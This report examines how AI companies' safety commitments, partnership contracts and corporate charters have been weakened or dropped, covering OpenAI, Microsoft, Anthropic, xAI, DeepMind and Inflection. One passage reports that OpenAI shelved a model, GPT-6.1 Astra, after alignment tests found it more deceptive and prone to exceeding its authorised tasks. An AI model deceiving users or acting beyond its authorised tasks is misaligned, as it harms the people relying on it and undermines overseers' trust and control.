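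The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Nvidia and Meta. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each scored at least 60% overall.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish anything about their conduct, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. The researchers also point out that outsiders cannot tell whether a company did something because of the commitment or would have done it anyway. The scores therefore measure openness better than promise-keeping, and because they stop at the end of 2024, they don't cover any effects of later investment.

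In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' written safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall came from companies leaving out commitments that a competitor had already put in writing.

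Their benchmark is demanding for such a young field, and the scoring involves judgement. They also scored whether a commitment appeared in the text, not whether the company kept it. Their findings about wording are more useful for judging durability. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left unclear who had the final decision. Some commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification. They observe that when a company keeps no changelog with reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell an honest correction from a retreat. Anthropic earned its 34% before version 3, while its policy still contained the pause.

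### A release that OpenAI held back

Promises of this kind do sometimes hold back a company's releases. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI wrote that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

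The safety standard held, and OpenAI applied it even though no outsider could compel it to. By then OpenAI had large cloud commitments to pay for and was competing closely with Anthropic and Google, conditions under which a sceptic would expect a safety standard to give way.

This case is a weaker test than it first appears, because safety and commercial interests partly aligned. Customers who give an AI agent access to their files and accounts do not want it to deceive them or exceed its instructions. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that made a biological attack easier, with no replacement due for a year.

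### Partners, rivals or new evidence

None of these amendments has a documented link to a named partner. Anthropic attributed the longer testing interval of 2024 and the insider footnote of 2025 to its experience of testing and its view of how a catastrophe would happen. OpenAI justified its 2025 clause by citing what rivals might release. Anthropic's leaders explicitly cited competition as a reason for version 3.

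New evidence about risk played an unusual part in version 3. Anthropic argued that it could no longer tell how safe its models were and that its rivals would carry on regardless. It did not argue that the models had turned out safer than it feared. Such uncertainty could equally have justified more caution, and Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards for that reason. The disadvantage of acting alone seems to have decided the question of the pause.

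Competition and dependence on investors are hard to separate, because a company that lost customers to a rival during a pause would also lose the money it needs for chips. Within weeks of the rewrite, Anthropic accepted Broadcom's revenue conditions, and Amazon's milestone payments followed in April. Investors and suppliers would plainly prefer a company that had not promised to pause. But the timing would look the same if Anthropic had dropped that promise for the reasons it gave and then kept raising money as before. Board minutes or correspondence with investors from the winter of 2025–26 could distinguish the two explanations, and neither is public.

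The policy's provisions about money and partners changed with less publicity than its pause commitment did. In 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its finances to support a pause. By May 2025, it had replaced that promise with one to "set expectations with internal stakeholders". Most of the computing contracts it has signed since then would require payment even during a pause. No document shows that the company dropped the financial promise in order to sign these contracts, but keeping it would have made them very hard to sign.

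Anthropic also weakened its commitment on companies that resell Claude. In 2023 it promised that its contracts with these distribution partners would include a mechanism binding them to the same or similar safety measures as its own. The 2026 version of the policy requires only that the Responsible Scaling Officer review major contracts for consistency with the policy. Anthropic may still insist on binding terms when it negotiates with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but it no longer publicly promises to. The policy also allows it to omit material from the published version of a Risk Report to honour a contract with a third party, if it discloses that it has done so.

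## Safety terms inside a partnership contract: OpenAI and Microsoft

A safety promise in a contract should be harder to drop than one in a policy, because the developer cannot change a contract alone. OpenAI made such a contractual promise in 2019, when Microsoft first invested in it, and the two companies removed it in April 2026. They have published much less about the joint board they also set up to review new models before release.

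### What the AGI clause did

OpenAI (2019) announced Microsoft's initial $1 billion investment in July of that year. It explained that its research needed a great deal of computing power, and that building a product to pay for it would have changed the company's focus. OpenAI would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them. The licence would not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the OpenAI Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

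OpenAI presented this limit as protection for its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, the company was founded partly out of worry that a single company might own the intellectual property in AGI. Taking money from one of the world's largest companies made that worry more pressing. OpenAI responded by capping investors' profits, at 100 times the investment for its first backers and at an undisclosed level for Microsoft, and by keeping AGI out of Microsoft's licence. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, told Kahn that the company would refuse to license even pre-AGI technology if that went against the mission.

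By November 2023 OpenAI had described the arrangement on its website, in a passage quoted by VentureBeat. Once the nonprofit's board decided that OpenAI had attained AGI, that AGI system would fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. OpenAI wrote that Microsoft had agreed to "leave AGI technologies and governance for the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity". Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, explains that Microsoft could have kept using the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones.

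### Who could declare AGI, and by what measure

When VentureBeat wrote about the arrangement, the board had six members, and three of them ran the company: Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something so operational, though he saw no legal obstacle. He thought a "big dispute" was possible if OpenAI was sincere about its nonprofit mission, since Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict with it. Microsoft supported Altman after the board dismissed him later that month, and directors who had opposed him left. Microsoft thus helped change the membership of the only body that could cut off its access to future OpenAI technology.

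The Charter's definition leaves open questions such as how much work counts as "most" and who measures it. In 2023, when Microsoft invested a further $10 billion, the companies added a financial measure. The news site The Information published two differing accounts of this measure. In December 2024, it reported that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

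The Information's June 2025 report, as summarised by The Decoder, describes a separate trigger called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI was capable of earning investors their maximum profits, which were capped at $92 billion for Microsoft as of 2023. OpenAI did not need to have earned the money yet, but Microsoft had to approve the method for determining whether the AI could earn it. The June account is more detailed and probably closer to the contract. Futurism, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, also describes "sufficient AGI" as something OpenAI could declare instead of AGI itself.

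The financial trigger makes sense as a way to end an investor's claim, since Microsoft's special rights could lapse once OpenAI was able to pay it everything due under the profit cap. The trigger makes much less sense as a safety measure, because profit is a poor guide to danger. A system might earn $100 billion by automating call centres, while one that helped somebody design a virus might earn almost nothing.

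### A clause worth bargaining over

By December 2024, OpenAI was considering dropping the clause. Data Center Dynamics, summarising the Financial Times, reports that this was because OpenAI wanted data centres that could cost at least $100 billion, and Microsoft or another large company might not pay for them if AGI could end its rights. Altman said at the time that OpenAI had not foreseen becoming a product company or needing so much capital, and would otherwise have chosen a different structure.

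By June 2025 Microsoft was pressing OpenAI to remove the clause, and OpenAI was refusing. Microsoft withheld the approval OpenAI needed to restructure its for-profit arm. OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not complete the conversion by the end of the year, according to The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. One compromise under discussion would have kept the clause but replaced AGI with artificial superintelligence, which is harder to reach, so the clause would have been less likely to take effect.

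Futurism reports that some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the start, and that Microsoft accepted it in 2019 because it was so far behind in AI. OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the release of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Another term reportedly barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030, so a declaration could have left it without OpenAI's newest models or the freedom to build equivalents.

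In September 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that the companies had signed a non-binding memorandum, and they completed the full agreement on 28 October.

### The October 2025 terms

Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the companies did not define. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone or with others. It supported OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation and held about 27% of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

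The extension of Microsoft's licence to 2032 was a larger change for safety than the panel, which received most of the coverage. OpenAI had told the public for years that the licence would not include an AGI system, and now it did. After this change, a verified AGI declaration would largely have determined the timing of commercial terms. It would have ended the exclusivity of Microsoft's rights and OpenAI's revenue-share payments, as well as Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods if that had not already expired in 2030.

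The panel addressed a real weakness in the board's old power to declare AGI. Siegler, a technology commentator, called that power a "huge conflict of interest", since OpenAI would have been judging a question on which its own contract depended. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies had not announced who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would apply or what AGI meant. On the published terms, the panel's job was to verify a declaration that OpenAI had already made, so it would have nothing to verify if OpenAI chose not to make one.

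### Two texts, 59 days apart

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding, including an investment from Amazon. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement the same day that none of it changed their agreement (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April, they announced that they had amended the agreement.

| Subject | Statement of 27 February 2026 | Announcement of 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" | Not mentioned |
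| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | "remains unchanged", which meant until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | "exclusive" | "non-exclusive", through 2032 |
| Sales through other clouds | Microsoft alone hosts standard requests from outside software to OpenAI's models | Allowed for all products, though they normally launch on Microsoft's cloud first |

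The companies did not say outright in the April announcement that the AGI clause was gone. Willison, Field (in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*) and Foley (2026, in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*) inferred it from the phrase about technology progress. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) confirmed it, citing a person familiar with Microsoft's position. Field adds that OpenAI may now never have to announce that it has reached AGI. The announcement also omits the phrase about safety guardrails on post-AGI models, though it may still be in the contract.

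Nothing suggests that the February statement was false. It described the contract as it stood that day and included no promise to keep it unchanged. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly negotiated the replacement contract themselves over a few weeks.

### What each company gained

OpenAI's plan to sell its products on Amazon's cloud led to the last renegotiation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft thought the plan might breach its rights and was considering legal action, the Financial Times reported. Each company therefore had leverage over the other, since Microsoft could try to block the Amazon deal and OpenAI could one day declare AGI.

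OpenAI and Microsoft gave up both threats. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told reporters. Microsoft kept its licence and its share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%, including revenue from sales on Amazon's and Google's clouds. It also stopped paying OpenAI the 20% it had owed on its own sales of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could now sell through any cloud provider, and its payments to Microsoft were capped and had an end date. The new terms were also easier to explain to investors before a possible stock market listing.

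OpenAI also gained some control over its research. It told reporters that it was winding down the transfer of frontier research to Microsoft, except what Microsoft needs to sell the products. This preserves part of the clause's original purpose, since the larger company will see less of how OpenAI builds its most advanced systems. The end of exclusivity also removes one obstacle to OpenAI's Charter promise to assist a safety-conscious rival.

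OpenAI had said it was reserving AGI for the "rest of humanity", but the public took no part in the negotiation, and nothing the companies published suggests that the contract gave outsiders enforceable rights. Only OpenAI could invoke the clause, which bound only Microsoft, so it lasted until OpenAI decided it would rather be free to sell through Amazon.

The clause might have stayed in the contract if it had not threatened Microsoft with losing technology it had invested in heavily. That threat gave Microsoft a reason to offer OpenAI a good deal to remove it.

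Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, challenged the bargain as part of a broader lawsuit accusing the company of abandoning its charitable mission. The case went to trial in 2026. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that the nonprofit had given up significant value in both the 2023 and 2025 deals without properly assessing what it received in return. He noted that the 2025 deal expanded Microsoft's claim to revenue if OpenAI achieved AGI. Microsoft's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford, according to Piedmont Exedra. Schizer answered that it could have had more money. They were arguing about price, which left open whether the nonprofit should have been willing to sell its control over AGI at all.

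### The case that it was a bad clause anyway

Many people would not miss the clause, because it depended on a term, AGI, that neither company's leader found useful. The Decoder reports that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. Nadella dismissed talk of having nearly reached it as benchmark-hacking and suggested economic growth of 10% a year as a better test. A court would have had very little to go on in deciding whether OpenAI had met the definition.

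The clause also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI, an announcement that should have served as a serious warning to the world. Under the October terms, a verified declaration would have ended the revenue share. At the reported 20% rate, that would have saved OpenAI $2 billion on every $10 billion of sales. OpenAI also had reasons to hold back, since Microsoft supplied much of its computing power and could have sued. Both incentives were unrelated to whether the declaration would be true.

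Even a well-timed declaration would have done little to make a dangerous system safer. It would have taken the system away from Microsoft and left it with OpenAI, and the published terms did not require more testing, stronger safeguards or a delay. The clause addressed the concentration of power in one large investor, which is a serious concern but a different one from a model that deceives its users or helps someone make a weapon.

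These objections are strong, and the clause was probably never much of a safeguard, but they don't explain why the companies dropped it. If the problem had been vagueness and self-interest, the October panel was a reasonable start on a remedy, and the companies could have improved it by naming its members and publishing its criteria. Instead, they scrapped the panel six months later, in an agreement they justified as giving both companies "greater predictability."

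### The Deployment Safety Board

The AGI clause was meant to deny Microsoft access to OpenAI's most powerful systems, but the Deployment Safety Board gave Microsoft a part in deciding whether a model was ready for release.

Microsoft (2023) described the joint board in a submission to Britain's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had together defined capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one went to the board before its first release or before its use in further products. Staff documented in detail the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them, sometimes with help from outside evaluators. Microsoft then separately reviewed the safety of the finished product. It said the board's processes began in 2021 and that the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft did not explain whether the board could veto a release,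 or what would happen if the two companies disagreed.

In the best-known test of the board, Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it, according to testimony in Musk's lawsuit by Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until 2024. She did not think the model had posed a huge risk, but TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she thought OpenAI needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were still low.

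TechCrunch counts the episode among the red flags that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in 2023. Windows Central reports that Altman had not disclosed the test, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. The CMA's finding that the dismissal was unrelated to Microsoft could still be right if the directors were troubled by Altman's silence and not by Microsoft's conduct.

Fortune (2023) and others reported that Microsoft's chatbot had unsettled users in India months before its launch in the new Bing. In response, a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor in early 2023 that the company had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models". The spokesperson was addressing complaints about the chatbot's behaviour, not a claim about a skipped review. The statement doesn't contradict Campbell, because a test that started in 2020 could have continued with newer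 models. The test would also have started before the board's processes existed. Engineers who later added a version of GPT-4 might have seen it as an update to an existing feature and not as a release that needed review. This is speculation, but a pre-release check could easily fail this way without anyone deciding to ignore it.

In a second allegation at the trial, this one against OpenAI, Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, was less critical of the review process. She said the methods of OpenAI's safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge.

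In the India episode, Microsoft allegedly used OpenAI's model, which it already had, before the joint safety check had taken place. The usual worry is that a partner will press a developer to weaken a safeguard, but nobody alleges that Microsoft did so here. A safety review binds a partner only if the partner's staff submit their work to it, and a developer that has already handed over its model may find out too late to stop them.

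It is unclear whether the board still meets. OpenAI and Microsoft did not mention it in any of their three announcements between October 2025 and April 2026. OpenAI's *Our structure* assigns safety oversight to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee and does not mention a joint body with Microsoft. The announcements dealt mostly with commercial terms, so the omission is only weak evidence that the board no longer exists.

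Joint review has become more awkward, however. Microsoft now has its own frontier models, as Sweezy (2026) reports in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, and OpenAI is sharing less of its research. A serious review would require OpenAI to show an unreleased model and its weaknesses to employees of a competitor.

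## How a company's charter and purpose can be changed, by vote or by takeover

A term in a partnership contract lasts only as long as its signatories want it. A certificate of incorporation should last longer, because the directors and the stockholders must both agree to change it, and the company must file the new wording with the state. Anthropic and the company through which OpenAI runs its business are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so the protection for their stated purposes starts with Delaware law, which requires little more than a bare majority to change them. A company can write stronger protection into its certificate, but a takeover can make even a strong certificate irrelevant.

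### From resolution to filing

Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the directors pass a resolution that contains the proposed amendment and declares it advisable. They then call a special meeting of stockholders or put the amendment to the next annual meeting, and the notice may summarise the change instead of printing it in full. Stockholders cannot begin the process themselves. According to Open Casebook, a free online collection of legal textbooks, the board and a majority of the stockholders can each block an amendment.

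A Delaware company's charter amendment passes if holders of more than half of all outstanding voting shares approve it, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. Companies listed on a stock exchange can use an easier count, based only on votes cast, to raise the number of shares they can issue, but not to change their purpose. The new wording takes effect when the company files a certificate of amendment with Delaware's Secretary of State.

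A private company can make these changes without a stockholder meeting. Unless its certificate forbids it, the holders of enough shares to win a vote can sign a written consent instead, without notifying anyone else in advance. The company must then promptly tell the stockholders who didn't sign, under a rule reprinted in *DE HB341*, a 2020 act of the Delaware General Assembly. If a founder and two investment funds hold most of the votes, they and a willing board could change the company's purpose within a day.

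Some amendments also need a separate vote of one class of shares. Even a class that normally has no vote gets one if the amendment would worsen its powers, preferences or special rights. The same applies, with some exceptions, if it would change the shares' par value (a nominal price in the certificate) or the number of shares of that class the company can issue. So Amazon, whose Anthropic shares carry no ordinary vote, would vote with the rest of its class on a proposal to cut that class's dividend rights.

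The right to a class vote is narrow. In 2022 the board of the broadcaster Fox proposed a charter amendment to shield its officers from damages for careless decisions. Holders of Fox's non-voting shares argued that they should have had a class vote because they were losing a right to sue. In an opinion on the Delaware Courts website, the state's Supreme Court held that the amendment did not affect a power, preference or special right of their class. By the same reasoning, non-voting investors, such as a cloud provider holding only non-voting shares, would probably get no vote on whether a company keeps its public purpose, because that purpose does not belong to any one class.

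### Locks a company can add

A certificate can require a larger majority, such as 75% or 85%, to change particular provisions. Delaware law requires the same supermajority to change the threshold itself, so a simple majority cannot repeal the threshold and then amend the purpose.

A company can create a special class of shares whose holder must approve any change to the purpose. Under the Delaware Code, the certificate defines the powers of each class, so a class with a single share could carry this veto. How well the veto protects the purpose depends on who holds the share, what would make that holder give it up, and whether the certificate sets a date or event that ends the veto.

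A staggered board delays a hostile takeover. If nine directors serve three-year terms and stockholders elect three each year, a hostile buyer who acquired most of the votes would usually need two annual meetings to install a majority. Only the board can propose a charter amendment, so the buyer could not force a change to the company's purpose before then. The delay does not protect the purpose if the existing directors want to change it.

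A company can also sign an agreement that gives a named stockholder the right to approve certain decisions, which Delaware's corporate statute has expressly allowed since August 2024. The signatories can cancel such an agreement between themselves, which is also the weakness of OpenAI's AGI clause. The agreement may also stay private, in which case outsiders would not know the protection had ever existed.

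### What a public benefit corporation must do

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, such a company must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The benefit must be a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. Directors must balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests, and the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct. At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement of its objectives for the benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, the relevant facts, and its assessment of its success.

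The duty to balance gives directors wide discretion. The law does not set weights for the competing interests, and a director satisfies the duty by making an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of it. Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict. A director whose wealth is in the company's shares can therefore decide that an early release serves humanity, and a court would have little reason to object.

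The reporting duty is weak too. The board picks the standards it reports against and has to send the report only to stockholders. *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020), a client note from the law firm Goodwin, contrasts this with the many states that require an outside evaluation and a public report every year. Both are optional in Delaware. Delaware also allows only stockholders with a substantial holding to sue over the balancing duty.

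Becoming a public benefit corporation does give a company's directors legal cover for restraint. Directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other people's interests only so far as doing so benefits stockholders in the long run. *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), by the Delaware law firm Potter Anderson, cites a 2010 ruling against the directors of the classified-advertising site craigslist, which held that because they had chosen a for-profit company, they had to promote its value for stockholders. A public benefit corporation that withheld a profitable but dangerous model would have a better answer to an investor who objected. This protection helps only if the directors want to be careful.

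### How the exit became easier

Delaware used to make public benefit corporation status hard to acquire or lose. Under the 2013 law, a conventional company could convert only if holders of 90% of every class of shares, including non-voting ones, approved. Legislators relaxed this in 2015, partly because companies had trouble getting so many votes. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) gives the later rule, which required approval from two-thirds of the voting stock to adopt the form, leave it, or amend the stated public benefit.

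The 2019 text also required the same two-thirds vote for a public benefit corporation to merge into a company that was not one itself and did not have identical public benefit provisions in its founding document. Without this rule, a majority could have avoided the two-thirds requirement by arranging a merger instead of an amendment.

On 16 July 2020 Delaware removed both requirements. A simple majority of the outstanding voting stock can now drop the status or reword the purpose, unless the company's certificate requires a larger vote. Potter Anderson presents the change as a way to encourage more companies to adopt the form, which makes sense because investors are more willing to try a structure they can leave. But the legislature lowered the vote for both adopting the form and giving it up, when it could have lowered the first and kept the two-thirds rule for the second.

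The same act abolished a right that some stockholders had before 2020. If their conventional company became a public benefit corporation, they could reject the change and have a court set a fair cash price for their shares. The public benefit provisions gave no equivalent right to people who had invested because of a company's purpose if the company later deleted it.

### One amendment under two rules

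Suppose an AI developer has 100 million voting shares and its board proposes deleting its public purpose. The founders and venture funds support the proposal. The cloud provider, the employees and a charitable foundation that holds shares to protect the purpose oppose it.

| Holder | Voting shares | Can block alone under a simple majority? | Can block alone under an 85% rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 35 million | No | Yes |
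| Cloud provider | 22 million | No | Yes |
| Venture funds | 18 million | No | Yes |
| Foundation | 16 million | No | Yes |
| Employees | 9 million | No | No |

Under a simple-majority rule, the amendment needs more than 50 million votes. The founders and venture funds have 53 million against the opponents' 47 million, so the amendment passes and removes the purpose from the charter. Under the two-thirds rule that applied until 2020, it would have needed almost 67 million votes, and the foundation and the cloud provider could have blocked it by themselves with their 38 million.

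Now suppose the certificate requires 85%. The amendment then needs 85 million votes, so anyone with more than 15 million can block it. The foundation can do so with its 16 million shares, because everyone else together has only 84 million votes.

However, the cloud provider, the founders and the venture funds also have vetoes. If the foundation later proposed a stricter purpose, such as one requiring the company to delay a model that failed its safety tests, the cloud provider could block it. An 85% rule protects the existing wording, even if it has turned out to be too weak. In a listed company with many small holders, a very high threshold can also stop changes that nearly everyone supports, because too few people vote.

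The foundation can lose its veto without a vote on the purpose. Directors can normally issue shares that the certificate already authorises without asking stockholders. If they sell 10 million new voting shares to an investor who favours the amendment, the total rises to 110 million and the 85% threshold to 93.5 million. The foundation's 16 million shares are then only 14.5% of the total, and the other stockholders hold 94 million, enough to pass the amendment. Issuing new shares would not remove a veto attached to a special share.

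A merger could also get around the 85% requirement. Most Delaware mergers need a majority of the outstanding voting stock, so unless the requirement expressly covers mergers, the founders and venture funds could approve a sale with their 53 million votes. The buyer would then own every share and could delete the purpose from the charter, whatever the voting threshold.

### xAI drops its benefit status

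Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, in 2023 and set it up as a benefit corporation in Nevada, as Peterson reported for The Information in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*. Its stated aim was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. The article adds that Nevada required an outsider to assess the company's compliance every year and required the company to publish a report. These duties were stricter than Delaware's.

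xAI's status as a benefit corporation lasted little more than a year. The company ended it by amending its charter in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), a survey of AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute describes the change as quiet and cites research by LASST, a legal advocacy group. Outsiders could look up the amended charter in state filings, but the news did not become public until after May 2025.

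Meanwhile, xAI was a plaintiff in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyers, Toberoff and Parkkinen (2025), still called xAI "a Nevada benefit corporation" in the *Second Amended Complaint* of 22 May, a year after it had stopped being one. They may have carried the description over from earlier filings. OpenAI (2025) made the same mistake in its counterclaims of 9 April, calling xAI a public benefit corporation, although it had a strong motive to find and publicise such a change by Musk. In July an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's survey, *Indicator Company Structure Mandate* (2025), still listed a Nevada benefit corporation with xAI's purpose, to "advance human scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe".

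The state filing did little to make the change visible, because nobody outside the company had a reason to check. If a benefit corporation has to publish an annual report, a missing report might attract attention, but only if someone is expecting it.

It is not clear why xAI gave up its benefit corporation status. The company announced $6 billion of new investment in the same month, and investors might have preferred a conventional company, but no public document links the change to the funding. Musk might equally have wanted to avoid the yearly assessment, or thought the label pointless. Supermajority rules would probably have made little difference, since Musk controlled the company.

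xAI then became part of larger businesses that Musk also controlled. It combined with X, his social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired it in February 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports that the deal valued xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), for its sale of shares to the public, identifies the parent as a Texas corporation. People who buy those shares own part of a company that launches rockets, rents computing power to Anthropic and trains Grok, and any purpose in the subsidiary's own documents is now for SpaceX to decide.

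If xAI had still been a benefit corporation when SpaceX bought it, SpaceX would have been the only stockholder and would have had no obvious reason to complain if xAI's directors neglected the public benefit. Enforcement would then have fallen to Nevada's attorney general, who, according to the Future of Life Institute, can sue a benefit corporation that departs from its mission. California's SB 53 also does not depend on stockholders. It counts affiliates' revenue, so a developer that joins a bigger company is more likely to come under its stricter rules.

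### DeepMind and its conditions

DeepMind's founders tried to protect the company's purpose when they sold it to Google in January 2014. Press reports at the time said that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board. A year later, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told the journalist Steven Levy that the deal also barred the use of DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes.

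According to a 2019 article in 1843, a magazine from the publisher of The Economist, Google and DeepMind also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would give the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created. On paper, this was a stronger promise than OpenAI's AGI clause, which only excluded the technology from Microsoft's licence. Google already owned all of DeepMind and was agreeing to give up control of what could be its most valuable product.

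Google never published the agreement or the names of the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether the board met or had any influence. DeepMind's founders evidently did not think the arrangement was enough, because they spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that a single company should not control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring, and DeepMind remained an ordinary subsidiary.

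DeepMind had little to bargain with. Its accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million, and that year its parent group wrote off £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed. A company that depends on its owner for chips, salaries and debt relief can't easily insist on leaving. Google had paid for the research and could reasonably object to funding a laboratory it no longer controlled. Hassabis gained influence in another way in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and put him in charge of both.

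Google made a wider promise about weapons in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. It published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In a blog post explaining the change, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Hassabis had negotiated the ban on military use of DeepMind's work eleven years earlier.

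He may sincerely have changed his mind, since the international situation had changed. The 2014 restriction may also have already lapsed in practice. In August 2024 TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations, out of concern that DeepMind's models were reaching them through Google's cloud business. Google replied that its work complied with its AI principles. The employees were not parties to the 2014 agreement and could not enforce it. Those who had negotiated it for DeepMind now worked for Google or had left.

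Conditions of sale can be stronger if someone independent keeps the right to enforce them. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement gave an independent board primary responsibility for the brand's social mission, while Unilever controlled its finances and operations. The board used this power to resist the closure of a factory in Vermont. In 2022 it sued Unilever for selling the brand's Israeli business to a local distributor, against the board's decision to stop sales in the occupied Palestinian territories. The judge refused to halt the sale, and the two sides settled on undisclosed terms that December. Still, the board had a published agreement and a right to go to court, and there is no sign that DeepMind's ethics board had either.

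### Inflection's staff move to Microsoft

Inflection AI, the Californian start-up behind the chatbot Pi, lost most of its roughly 70 employees to Microsoft in March 2024 without amending its purpose or being sold. Microsoft also hired two of its founders, Karén Simonyan and Mustafa Suleyman, and put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI products. Press reports put Microsoft's payment at about $650 million, nearly all of it for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and the rest for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to repay its investors, including Microsoft.

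Inflection was a public benefit corporation and one of the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments of July 2023. It also published a safety policy before Britain's AI summit that November. These documents stayed in place when the staff left, but Inflection appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI services to businesses.

Little was lost in this case, because the staff moved to Microsoft, which had signed the same White House commitments. More would be lost if a developer had stricter rules than its buyer. If most of Anthropic's researchers moved to a company with a weaker safety framework, for example, Anthropic's certificate and trust would remain in force but would have no power over the researchers' new work.

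A licensing deal like Inflection's can avoid most of the protections in a company's charter. Inflection did not change its purpose, so it needed no vote on that, and there was no merger to trigger a supermajority vote. Delaware requires a stockholder vote when a company sells substantially all of its assets, but Inflection kept its models and only licensed them.

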